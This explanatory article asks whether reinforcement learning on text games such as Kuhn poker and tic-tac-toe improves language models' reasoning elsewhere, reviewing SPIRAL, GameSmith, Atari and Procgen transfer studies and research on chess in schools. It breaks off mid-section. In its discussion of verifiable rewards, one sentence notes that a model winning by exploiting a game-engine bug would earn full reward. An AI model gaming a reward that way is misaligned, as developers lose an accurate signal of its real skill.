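# Does training language models on games improve reasoning and planning elsewhere?

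## What transfer of skill means and how it is measured

Game training means updating a language model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of games it plays. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on games as simple as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a betting game with a three-card deck, and then tested them on mathematics, logic and other subjects that weren't part of the games. Many of these groups report higher scores. If the gains come from skills learned in the games, then games, where practice is easy to provide, could improve models at tasks where practice is hard to provide. Checking this takes some care, because scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the games.

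### How a language model learns from a game

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so when given a question it may answer, keep writing after the answer, or produce more questions. Further training to follow instructions or to reason at length turns it into a post-trained model, the kind used in chatbots.

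Reinforcement learning is one form of that further training. In a game it works like this. The model receives the position as text: the rules, its card, the bets so far. It writes out some reasoning and then an action. A Kuhn poker player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet might reason that calling loses two chips while folding loses one, and then fold. A program called the game engine reads the action, ignores the reasoning, updates the position and hands the turn to the other player. At the end the engine awards +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that responses from won games become slightly more likely and responses from lost games slightly less. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, a system for training on machine-written games, give the adjustment from one game as

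$$(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$$

where $R$ is the result, $b$ is a baseline, and the last factor is the change to the network that would make the model's responses in that game more probable. The baseline estimates the result a player in that seat should expect, which matters because most games favour whoever moves first. If the first player averages +0.2, a win from that seat counts for 0.8 and a loss for −1.2.

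The result of a game determines the reward for every response in it, including blunders, so training can distinguish good moves from bad ones only on average, over thousands of games. The reward doesn't score the reasoning directly, but training still changes it, because text that leads to winning moves becomes more probable along with the moves. Most of the hope for transfer comes from this change in reasoning, since a habit of working through cases one by one in English could in principle appear in an algebra solution as easily as in a poker hand.

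A reward of this kind is a verifiable reward, meaning that fixed rules compute it without human judgement. Verifiable rewards are also the standard way to train models on mathematics and code, where the developer needs a question and a checkable answer but no worked solution (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Absolute Zero*). A game needs no prepared answer either, because its rules determine who won. But the reward doesn't depend on how the model won, so a model that won by exploiting a bug in the game engine would receive the same +1 as one that played well.

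The opponent can be a fixed program, a different model or the model itself. In self-play, the same model plays every side, so its opponent improves with it. The games are usually zero-sum, which means that one side's gain equals the other side's loss. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of three such games. Because gains and losses cancel out, the model's average result against itself is zero however strong it becomes. To measure progress, researchers have to test the model against a different opponent or on a different task.

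### Near and far

The terms "near transfer" and "far transfer" come from psychology. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as skill carrying over between closely related domains, such as algebra and geometry, and far transfer as skill carrying over between loosely related ones, such as algebra and Chinese. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, give a more everyday example of near transfer, in which someone who drives one car can also drive another model. Gobet and Sala (2022) acknowledge that their definition is qualitative and leaves some cases ambiguous, and they allow for degrees in between. These degrees are well suited to studying language models, because an experimenter can make the test less like the training game in small steps.

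Near transfer can be to a modified version of the training game or to a different game. For a model trained on tic-tac-toe, the smallest step is to draw the board with other marks or name the squares differently. The game is unchanged, but the model receives only text and has to learn that two renderings describe the same position. A bigger step changes a rule, such as banning an opening move in the centre, or enlarges the board to five by five. A still bigger step is a game the model has never played, though a new game with hidden cards is a borderline case of near transfer.

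A logic puzzle has explicit rules, like tic-tac-toe, but no opponent, so people could reasonably disagree about whether transfer to it is near or far. Competition mathematics is far transfer because its problems have no board or moves and require knowledge that tic-tac-toe doesn't teach. A project lasting months is even further from the game, since its rules are loose, its feedback comes late and is open to dispute, and other people revise their plans while it runs. The usual test sets for reasoning consist of questions that a model answers in a single response, so even an excellent score on them doesn't show that skill transfers to such projects.

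Transfer distance is how much a test differs from the training game. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before it trains on a game such as poker, so a higher algebra score afterward may reflect more reliable use of an ability it already had (elicitation) instead of a new one (acquisition).

### Games made out of the test subject

Some self-play experiments can look like evidence of transfer from games when they aren't, because "self-play" covers not only games such as poker and tic-tac-toe but also proposer–solver training, in which a model sets problems and then tries to solve them. In Absolute Zero, a well-known example by Zhao and colleagues, one model proposes small programming tasks and attempts them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The proposer's reward is zero for tasks the solver always or never gets right, and otherwise one minus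 the solver's success rate, which favours tasks that are hard but possible. The model uses no outside data, but it trains entirely on code, so its coding gains are improvements in the skill it practised. Its gains in mathematics, which averaged 10.9 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2 for another, are transfer from programming.

Sometimes the training instructions name the subject that is later tested. In R-Zero, a system of the same type, a question-writer sets problems for a solver. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reprints the question-writer's prompt, which describes the model as an "expert competition-math problem setter" and lists algebra, geometry and number theory among the permitted fields. If the solver then improves at competition mathematics, the improvement is the result of practice in that subject rather than transfer.

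Games in which models judge answers have the same problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, built a game with three roles. A prover solves a problem, and then one of two critics responds, either pointing out a real mistake or inventing a false one. The prover wins by keeping a right answer or correcting a wrong one, without knowing which kind of critic it faces. After two rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 49.4 to 51.7 on MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. But the training problems came from the training portions of the two collections that supplied the tests. The experiment is therefore evidence that arguing over mathematics problems helps a model solve mathematics problems, but not that the skill transfers to other kinds of task.

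A rough check that works for most of these cases is to ignore the competition and look at what the model was reading and writing about. This was cards and chips in Kuhn poker, and school mathematics in the prover's game.

### How much of a gain belongs to the games

When a model is trained on real games and tested on tasks very unlike them, the obvious measure is gross transfer, the score after training minus the score before. This may include gains that don't depend on the games, because almost any further training may raise a score, especially for a base model. For example, the model may learn to finish its answers or to put them where the grading program reads them, which it would probably have learned just as well from other material.

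A control condition deals with this. It is a comparison run that leaves out the ingredient under test and keeps everything else. Attributable transfer is the gross gain minus the gain of the control:

$$\text{attributable} = (S_{\text{games}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

In an invented example, a model scores 40 on a mathematics test before game training and 50 after it. A second copy of the same starting model, the control, trains for just as long on something other than games and scores 47. Gross transfer is 10 points, but the control gained 7 without any games, so 3 points are attributable to the games. Because both copies started from the same score, subtracting the control's final score from the game-trained model's gives the same result.

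The measured effect then depends heavily on the control. Gobet and Sala argue that the control should differ from the training being tested only in the element thought to produce the benefit. When Sala and Gobet pooled experiments on music lessons for children, the lessons appeared to raise cognitive and academic skills by 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive control groups, but by only 0.03 compared with groups that did another activity. They recommend that future studies test participants before training and include both kinds of comparison group. In language-model experiments, the starting model without the added training serves as the passive control, and it is often the only comparison.

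GameSmith includes a controlled comparison. Before any reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues used distillation, training a base model of 4 billion parameters to imitate the outputs of a stronger model that was playing their games against itself. The base model's average over 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5. With the same stronger model and the same budget, but reasoning data without games, the average reached 60.8. The gross gain was therefore 17.0 points, and the attributable gain, which is the difference between the two trained averages, was 1.7.

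Training on games alone produced the full 17-point gain, which might be valuable to an engineer short of good reasoning problems. The 1.7 points are the margin by which games beat the alternative, not the share of the benefit that games contributed. That margin is the relevant figure for judging whether there is something special about play. The comparison covers only imitation, so it leaves open what a control would show for the reinforcement learning that followed.

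Some published measures of transfer are gross measures, with no control subtracted. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Transferability Index for models trained on mathematics: the average relative gain on other tasks, divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, times 100. Both gains are measured from the starting model. Dividing by the mathematics gain can also make the index large when that gain is small. One of the paper's models, trained by imitation, gets an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, against 79.6 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model's average mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, while its score on a single planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Mathematics practice is unlikely to have taught it that much planning. More likely, the starting model's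 10.7 understated what it could do.

### Attempts, runs and luck

A language model samples its answers with an element of chance, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and researchers often estimate it by averaging over several attempts. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$ and 32 attempts, that chance is 97%. Training that raised $p$ to 0.5 would multiply pass@1 by five but raise pass@32 only from 97% to nearly 100%. A problem with $p = 0$ stays unsolved at any k. Whether a model appears to have improved can therefore depend on which measure is used, and most claims of transfer rest on pass@1.

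Pass@1 is also noisy on small tests. AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs. When they re-evaluated published models under the same conditions, several gains that developers had credited to reinforcement learning were within the range of random variation.

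Averaging over attempts reduces only the noise from testing. It gives a precise score for one trained model, but that model depends partly on chance, because the random seed also determines things like which games come up in training. Self-play probably adds to this variation, since a model's early play affects the opponent it faces later. Measuring the variation between training runs requires repeating the training with different seeds.

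Studies that repeat training runs report very different amounts of variation between them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study that did not involve games, compared three runs that differed only in their random seed. Their results differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried, and the share of responses in which the model never produced the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to code, reports much less variation, with standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

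In the invented example, 3 points were attributable to the games. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single game run will beat a single control run by 3 points or more about one time in seven even when the games add nothing. Greater certainty requires more runs. An experimenter might accept a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm and a one-in-five risk of missing a real effect. If the standard deviation were as large as 5 points, the standard formula for comparing two averages would then require 16 training runs per condition to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. Each run of the smallest SPIRAL model took about 25 hours on eight high-end processors, so 44 runs with games and 44 without would take three months on that machine. With a standard deviation of 1 point, two or three runs per condition would be enough to detect a 3-point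 gain. A gap of 1.7 points, like the one between games and ordinary reasoning data in GameSmith, could be a real effect or chance variation, depending on which of these standard deviations applies.

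## Why skill at one game rarely carried over in game-playing programs and human players

For most of the history of game-playing programs, a program's skill at one game did not help it play another. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, can look like an exception. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero was given the rules of a game and then played millions of games against itself. Within a day it was beating the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program. It used the same learning algorithm for all three games, with almost identical settings.

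But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting each time from random values, so the chess network learned from 44 million games of chess and no shogi. AlphaZero therefore showed that one method can learn several games. The experiment didn't test whether learning one game makes a program better at the next.

### Two obstacles to transfer

The AlphaZero chess network takes as input 119 eight-by-eight grids, which record details such as where each kind of piece stands and who may still castle, and outputs probabilities over 4,672 moves. The Go network takes 17 grids of 19 by 19 and outputs probabilities over 362 moves. The chess network couldn't play Go unless someone rebuilt its first and last layers, and it has no way to take an algebra problem as input. A trained shogi network can't play Go well either, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement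 learning, counts as a failure of transfer, but the network couldn't have succeeded because its input and output formats don't fit Go.

Transfer can fail because the network has no way to receive the other task, or because its skill is specific to the game. For example, a network might have learned that certain arrangements of pieces tend to win, which is useless in a task without those pieces. AlphaZero had no way to receive other tasks, so its case doesn't show how specific its skill was. Testing that requires experiments in which the old and new tasks share the same inputs and outputs.

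### Atari games with one screen and one joystick

Atari video games meet that condition fairly well. Each produces a screen image and accepts some of the same 18 joystick actions, so a single network can play any of them. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained one network on 13 games by having it copy a separate expert for each, a method called distillation. They then replaced its output layer and trained it on seven new games, comparing it with a network of the same design that started from random weights. The experiment therefore measured a head start in learning, which is a weaker form of transfer than playing a new game well at the first attempt.

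The head start was large in three of the seven games. After 2 million frames of Breakout, a network pretrained only to copy the experts' moves scored 102 points and the beginner scored 5. By 10 million frames the beginner had nearly caught up, with 259 points to the pretrained network's 311. In Krull and Road Runner the benefit came mostly at the start of training, and in Gopher there was no clear benefit. Pretraining hurt performance in Robotank, where the pretrained network scored 23 points after 10 million frames and the beginner scored 34. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that Pong, one of the 13 practice games, taught the network to detect a moving ball, which Breakout and Video Pinball also require. Robotank is a 3D first-person tank game, unlike any game the network had practised.

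Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, tried to keep the benefits of earlier training without the harm. They froze the network that had learned an earlier game and let a new network use its internal features while learning the next one. After practice on three games, the earlier training helped in eight of 12 new games and hurt in two. On the Atari games, the simplest version averaged 132 over the whole of training, on a scale where training from scratch scores 100. Ordinary retraining of the whole old network scored about the same, at 133, while retraining only its output layer scored 41.

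Rusu and colleagues also ran an unusually good control, in which the new network was connected to a frozen network with random weights that had never learned a game. On the Atari games this control scored 96, where training from scratch is 100, so the extra network alone explained none of the benefit. On versions of Pong with the picture flipped, recoloured or covered in noise, the control scored 134, and the network connected to a trained one scored 209. Nearly a third of the apparent gain on Pong therefore didn't come from having played it before. All of these figures average the best three of 25 runs, so they probably overstate how well every method performs, including training from scratch.

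### The same game, slightly changed

Transfer between Atari games was patchy, which is unsurprising because the games have different goals and graphics. Failures within a single game are more revealing. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained a program to score 302 points, then made background changes that a person would barely notice, such as adding a rectangle or some diagonal lines. The score fell to between 0 and 3. Further training on the altered game took at least as long as learning it from scratch.

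They then trained a second network to redraw each altered frame so that it looked like ordinary Breakout. With the redrawn frames as input, the original program scored between 300 and 362 without further training. The altered game had the same screen and controls, and the program's skill was still useful there, but the program couldn't apply it until the frames looked like the ones it had been trained on.

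Difficulty recognizing objects may not fully explain why skill failed to transfer. *Schema Networks* (2017) reports tests on altered layouts of Breakout, such as one with the paddle a few pixels higher. The experimenters gave a standard reinforcement learning program extra inputs that labelled the bricks, the ball and the paddle, so it had much less need to interpret the picture. It still averaged 11 points with the raised paddle, while a different kind of system that learned how the objects move and used that knowledge to plan averaged 41. This fits the idea that the standard program had learned reactions suited to one layout. But it had trained on only 200,000 frames, against 43 million in Gamrian and Goldberg's experiment, and the paper gives no score for it on ordinary Breakout, so it's hard to tell how much skill it had to transfer.

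The cleanest measurements come from games whose levels are generated by a program. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The experimenters could therefore train on any number of levels and test on new ones from the same generator, with the same controls, goal and visual style. The results below are for the better of the two standard networks they compared.

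| Number of training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |

After training on a hundred levels, the network got nearly all of them right but still failed a third of the new ones. A human player would have understood the game after two or three levels. With thousands of training levels, the gap between trained and new levels closed, presumably because memorising was no longer the easiest way to score.

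Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 such games, and found that closing the gap could take as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained programs on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in the older Atari experiments. The programs became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game. Some of the impressive Atari scores of that period may have come from similar memorising. Although the Procgen games share a screen format and a set of actions, these experiments trained programs on one game at a time, so they measure transfer between levels rather than the larger step of transfer between games.

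The size of these gaps depends partly on how experimenters measure them. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained networks with random play on the same levels. In the game Miner, random play scored 1.17. A trained network scored 5.93 on unseen levels when it sampled actions from its probabilities, but only 0.60, worse than random play, when it always took the most probable action. The game Heist is a more convincing example of failure to generalize, because longer training raised the score on the training levels from near the random level to about twice that, while the score on unseen levels didn't change.

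### What a language model changes

All of these programs were small networks trained from scratch. A language model, by contrast, can be given any task that can be written down, and it answers in text. SPIRAL and similar experiments can therefore test for far transfer by giving a model that has just trained on Kuhn poker an algebra problem. The model can also be told that a rule has changed, whereas a Breakout program received information only through the screen.

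This supplies the missing channel, but the skill learned may still be specific to the game. The CoinRun networks had a working channel to every new level and still failed a third of them. A language model trained on chess could likewise improve only at chess. Redrawing the board with unfamiliar marks might also make it play worse, as the rectangle did with the Breakout program. A language model has already learned a great deal before it trains on the game, which gives the new training more to build on. But a gain elsewhere may then come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

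### Training on many games at once

The CoinRun table suggests varying the training so much that specific tricks stop working. Several groups have tried this with whole games instead of levels. In 2021, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team trained agents in XLand, a simulated playground where a program generates both the landscape and the rules (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). The agents played around 700,000 different games. They received each game's goal as an input, so the experimenters could give them new goals. Without further training, the final agent earned at least some reward on every test level that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played.

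*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, published by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team in 2023, presented a successor called AdA that worked out unfamiliar tasks over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. Both systems carried skill over to new games, but those games took place in the same simulator, with the same physics and the same kinds of objects, and neither system could be tested outside it.

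*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes Gato, a single network trained by imitation on 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it had practised all of these. Its range shows that one network can hold many skills, but not that learning one improves another. Gato needed further training on demonstrations for unfamiliar tasks, and its earlier training gave it no advantage on one of them, the Atari game Boxing.

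More recent agents start from a model already trained on language and images. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model. The agent plays from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse as a person would. The team trained it in seven commercial games and three research environments, mainly on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable rewards. In Minecraft, which it hadn't trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in two. With a person giving it instructions, it also completed the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game with tools and terrain it hadn't encountered before.

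Some of this success comes from Gemini rather than from training on games. SIMA 1 wasn't built on a Gemini model, so comparing the two agents mixes the effects of practice and general knowledge, and Gemini's training data includes plenty about Minecraft. But without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, so general knowledge alone was not enough to act in a game. The model seems to have learned from practice how to operate a game, and that skill then carried over to other games with similar controls.

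The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 outside games, which is rare in this line of work. Compared with the model it started from, the finished agent scored 8.4% lower on a coding test, 15.4% lower on AIME mathematics problems and 19.5% lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its scores fell even though the team had mixed ordinary, non-game data into the training to protect these abilities. The team describes the losses as minor, which is fair for an agent whose job is to move a character around, but the results show no sign of far transfer from games to reasoning. They are only limited evidence against the text-game experiments, because most of SIMA 2's training taught it which keys to press and comparatively little rewarded working through a problem in words.

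*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, reports a similar agent trained on a much larger collection, with recordings from more than 500 games. It has the most direct evidence that training on some games improves performance in another. An agent trained without the other games succeeded at 42% of Minecraft tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens (word fragments and similar units of data) from other games raised this to 65%, and adding images, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. There was no control agent trained on the same amount of extra non-game data, so it isn't clear how much of the 23-point gain came from the games and how much from having more data.

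Game-TARS also did well on games it had not been trained on. In two of four browser games, its best result beat first-time human players' best, though the experimenters paused each game while the model computed its next move. In the shooting game ViZDoom, it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, leading general models of 2025, on almost every map. Its last phase of training also included programming and research tasks, which the developers hoped would make it a general computer user. But all the reported tests were in games or simulators, so the results are evidence of near transfer only.

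### Chess lessons and schoolchildren

A child who has learned chess can also read a mathematics problem, so if chess doesn't help with it, the likely reason is that the skill is specific to chess. This makes research on chess in schools a useful comparison, and there is a fair amount of it because the idea that chess teaches children to think has long been popular.

In 2016 Sala and Gobet pooled 24 studies in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* and found that children who had chess lessons did better by 0.34 standard deviations overall. The effect was larger in mathematics (0.38) than in reading (0.25), and it grew with the length of the course. But as with the music lessons, hardly any of the studies had an active control group, so the benefit could have come from the novelty of the lessons, the enthusiasm of an outside teacher or the children's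 own expectations.

Sala, Gobet and their colleagues then ran the comparison themselves in *Does Chess Instruction Improve Mathematical Problem-Solving Ability?* (2017). In the first of two experiments, with 233 pupils in the third and fourth grades, one group learned chess for 25 hours, another learned checkers and a third learned neither. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in mathematical problem-solving. The second experiment replaced checkers with Go and also found no significant difference, but with only 52 pupils it could have missed a small or moderate effect. In both experiments, the chess group did not significantly outperform even the pupils who learned neither game, so the use of an active control group can't be the only reason the earlier benefit failed to appear.

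The largest trial, which Jerrim and colleagues evaluated in 100 English primary schools, had a similar result. Schools chosen at random offered whole classes about 30 hours of chess teaching. A year later, their pupils did no better in national mathematics tests than pupils in the other schools. The trial had only a passive control group, which should have made a benefit easier to find, but it can't rule out a benefit that faded within the year.

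In *Your Move* (2017), Rosholm, Mikkelsen and Gumede studied Danish schools that replaced one mathematics lesson a week with a lesson based on chess. They tended to find higher mathematics scores, which they take as evidence that knowledge from chess can transfer. Supporters of this approach can reasonably argue that 30 hours of learning to play is a poor test, and that children need help to see what chess problems and mathematics problems have in common. But the Danish lessons taught mathematics using chess as material. Pupils practised the subject they were tested on, as language models do in the game where they argue over mathematics problems, so the gain may be better evidence for a way of teaching mathematics than for transfer from chess.

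In 2021, Islam, Lee and Nicholas published a randomised experiment on a chess course for primary school pupils in Bangladesh. Their clearest finding was that pupils who had learned chess were more willing to take risks almost a year after the course. Mathematics scores rose too, but that result became much less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

Research on chess experts may explain why the skill is so specific. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master could replace far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were arranged randomly. Much of the master's strength apparently came from knowing a very large number of chess patterns, which don't occur in algebra. If so, the parts of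 chess skill that don't depend on patterns, such as checking the opponent's best reply before moving, should transfer better. A few dozen hours of lessons may be too few to make that a habit, and the school studies don't show whether a much longer course would.

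## From self-play on text games to mathematics and general reasoning

A language model can play thousands of games in a day, and it writes out its reasoning at every move. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test whether this practice helps outside the game. They trained two open models on Adversarial Taboo, a word game for two players. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to trick the defender into using it in conversation, but isn't allowed to say it. The defender wins by announcing the correct word and loses by announcing a wrong one. The game is a draw if nobody has won after a set number of turns. A program can decide the result by searching the transcript for the word.

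Open models at the time often broke the rules, so Cheng and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate GPT-4's play. They then ran three rounds of self-play using a list of 50,000 common words. In each round, they trained the model on the winner's side of each game, along with ordinary instruction-following examples to protect its general language skills. The method is called SPAG.

After self-play on Taboo, Llama-2-7B's average over eight tests, most of them tests of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 52.6. A control that imitated GPT-4 and then trained on the ordinary examples, with no self-play, reached 51.2. Self-play therefore added 1.4 points over the control, and about 1 point in the same comparison for a larger model, Baichuan-2-13B. The gains grew with each round. Self-play on two guessing games with no adversary, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, left Llama-2 slightly below its starting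 score, so the choice of game seems to matter. Taboo may have an advantage that has little to do with strategy, since talking about many different words covers many of the everyday topics in common-sense tests.

### Both sides of a three-card game

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues dropped the GPT-4 stage and chose three games with almost no subject matter: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players who value five resources differently trade to try to increase the value of what they hold. The current version, from the ICLR 2026 conference, has more comparisons than the 2025 preprint.

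Kuhn poker is played with three cards, which are a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes) or bets one more chip. After a bet, the other player can fold and lose the chip already in the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins the two chips in the pot. If the second player bets instead, the first player must fold or call.

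Suppose the model, in the first seat, holds the queen and checks. The engine now shows the same model the game from the second seat, where it holds the jack. It bets, hoping that the other player will fold. Back in the first seat, the model knows that its opponent has either the jack or the king. Folding costs one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so if $p$ is the probability that the bet is a bluff, calling earns on average

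$$2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$$

This is better than −1 whenever $p$ is above one quarter. The model decides that a bluff is likely enough, calls, and wins.

The engine gives the first seat +1 and the second seat −1, with no reward for any of the moves along the way. A full game in SPIRAL seems to last several hands, since in one published example the model recalls earlier rounds, but there is still only one result at the end. The update then uses the text from both seats:

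$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} A_p \sum_{t \in T_p} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t, p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the seat, $T_p$ is the set of turns played from that seat, $s_t$ is the position, and $y_t$ is the model's whole response, including its reasoning. The advantage $A_p$ is the seat's result, adjusted for that seat's usual result. In the example, the check and the call become slightly more likely and the bluff slightly less likely.

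The bluff may still have been a good idea. In the best strategy for this game, a second player with the jack bluffs one time in three after a check, so an opponent with the queen does equally well by folding or calling. The model can approach that frequency only over many games, as successful bluffs lead it to bluff more often and failed ones less often.

### A separate baseline for each seat

Liu and colleagues call their adjustment role-conditioned advantage estimation. For each game and each seat, they keep a running mean $b$ of past results, which they update after every game and then subtract from the new result $R$:

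$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b$$

They set the decay rate $\alpha$ to 0.95. For example, suppose the running mean for the first seat in Kuhn poker is 0.10 and the player in that seat wins, for a reward of 1. The new mean is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, and the advantage is 1 − 0.145 = 0.855. The rule updates the mean before subtracting it, so each result is partly compared with itself. This is harmless because substituting one formula into the other gives $A = \alpha(R - b_{\text{old}})$, so every advantage shrinks by the same 5%.

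Each seat needs its own mean because the seats are unequal. The first player won 43% of self-play games at the start of training and 62% by the end. A single baseline for both seats wouldn't correct for this, because one seat's gain is the other's loss and the shared mean would stay near zero. Moves would tend to look good if they came from the stronger seat and bad if they came from the weaker one, whatever their quality.

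Without the baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, such as a bare "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, the responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the scores rose. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The reward also does little to prevent it, because a model that bets without thinking still wins about half its games against a copy that does the same.

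This suggests that whatever carries over from the games depends on the written reasoning. But almost any model that stopped working through problems would do badly at mathematics, so the collapse isn't strong evidence about what the games contribute when training goes well.

### Gains in mathematics and general reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested each model on six sets of mathematics problems and two broader tests: GPQA Diamond, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The table gives the average of the eight scores. The models in the imitation column trained on 25,000 games won by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, instead of playing games themselves.

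| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on all five models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the difference is probably not luck, because over three training runs with different seeds, self-play averaged 44.5 with a spread of 0.5, while imitation averaged 39.6 with a spread of 0.4. Doubling the number of games to imitate didn't change the average, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap either.

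The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while the two post-trained models, Llama and DeepSeek, gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another post-trained model, and report that its average rose from 74.1 to 75.9. But the eight scores they list for it average 74.3 before training and 75.3 after, a gain of 1.0 rather than 1.8, and its scores fell on three of the eight tests. For models that already reason well, the benefit seems real but small at best.

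Most of the improvement in Qwen3-4B-Base came from Kuhn poker, which on its own raised the average to 43.4, compared with 41.3 for tic-tac-toe and 40.0 for negotiation. Liu and colleagues argue that the games develop complementary skills, but training on all three scored only 1.1 points higher than poker alone, and poker with tic-tac-toe scored lower, at 41.3. Without repeated runs for these combinations, it's hard to say whether variety helped.

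After training on a three-card poker game, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 30.6 to 40.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 47.2 to 58.5 on MMLU-Pro. The game can't have taught the model any chemistry, so the training must have changed how it used what it already knew. Liu and colleagues point to habits of reasoning, such as going through cases one at a time. Some of the improvement may just come from giving usable answers more often. Octothinker started at 22.1 on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 expected from guessing among the four options, so it was probably failing to give a usable answer to some of the questions.

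Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems. This is a demanding comparison because six of the eight tests are in mathematics. The mathematics-trained model averaged 46.0. It scored 83.0 on MATH500, against 78.2 for the game-trained model, but was slightly behind on MMLU-Pro. Training on games and then mathematics gave an average of 46.5, and mathematics followed by games gave 48.1. Games therefore came close to replacing mathematics problems, and they added about 2 points to a model already trained on such problems. Some of those 2 points may come from the additional training itself, because no control had the same amount of extra training without games.

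### The choice of opponent

To test whether self-play itself matters, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base against Mistral Small 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and a program that moves at random.

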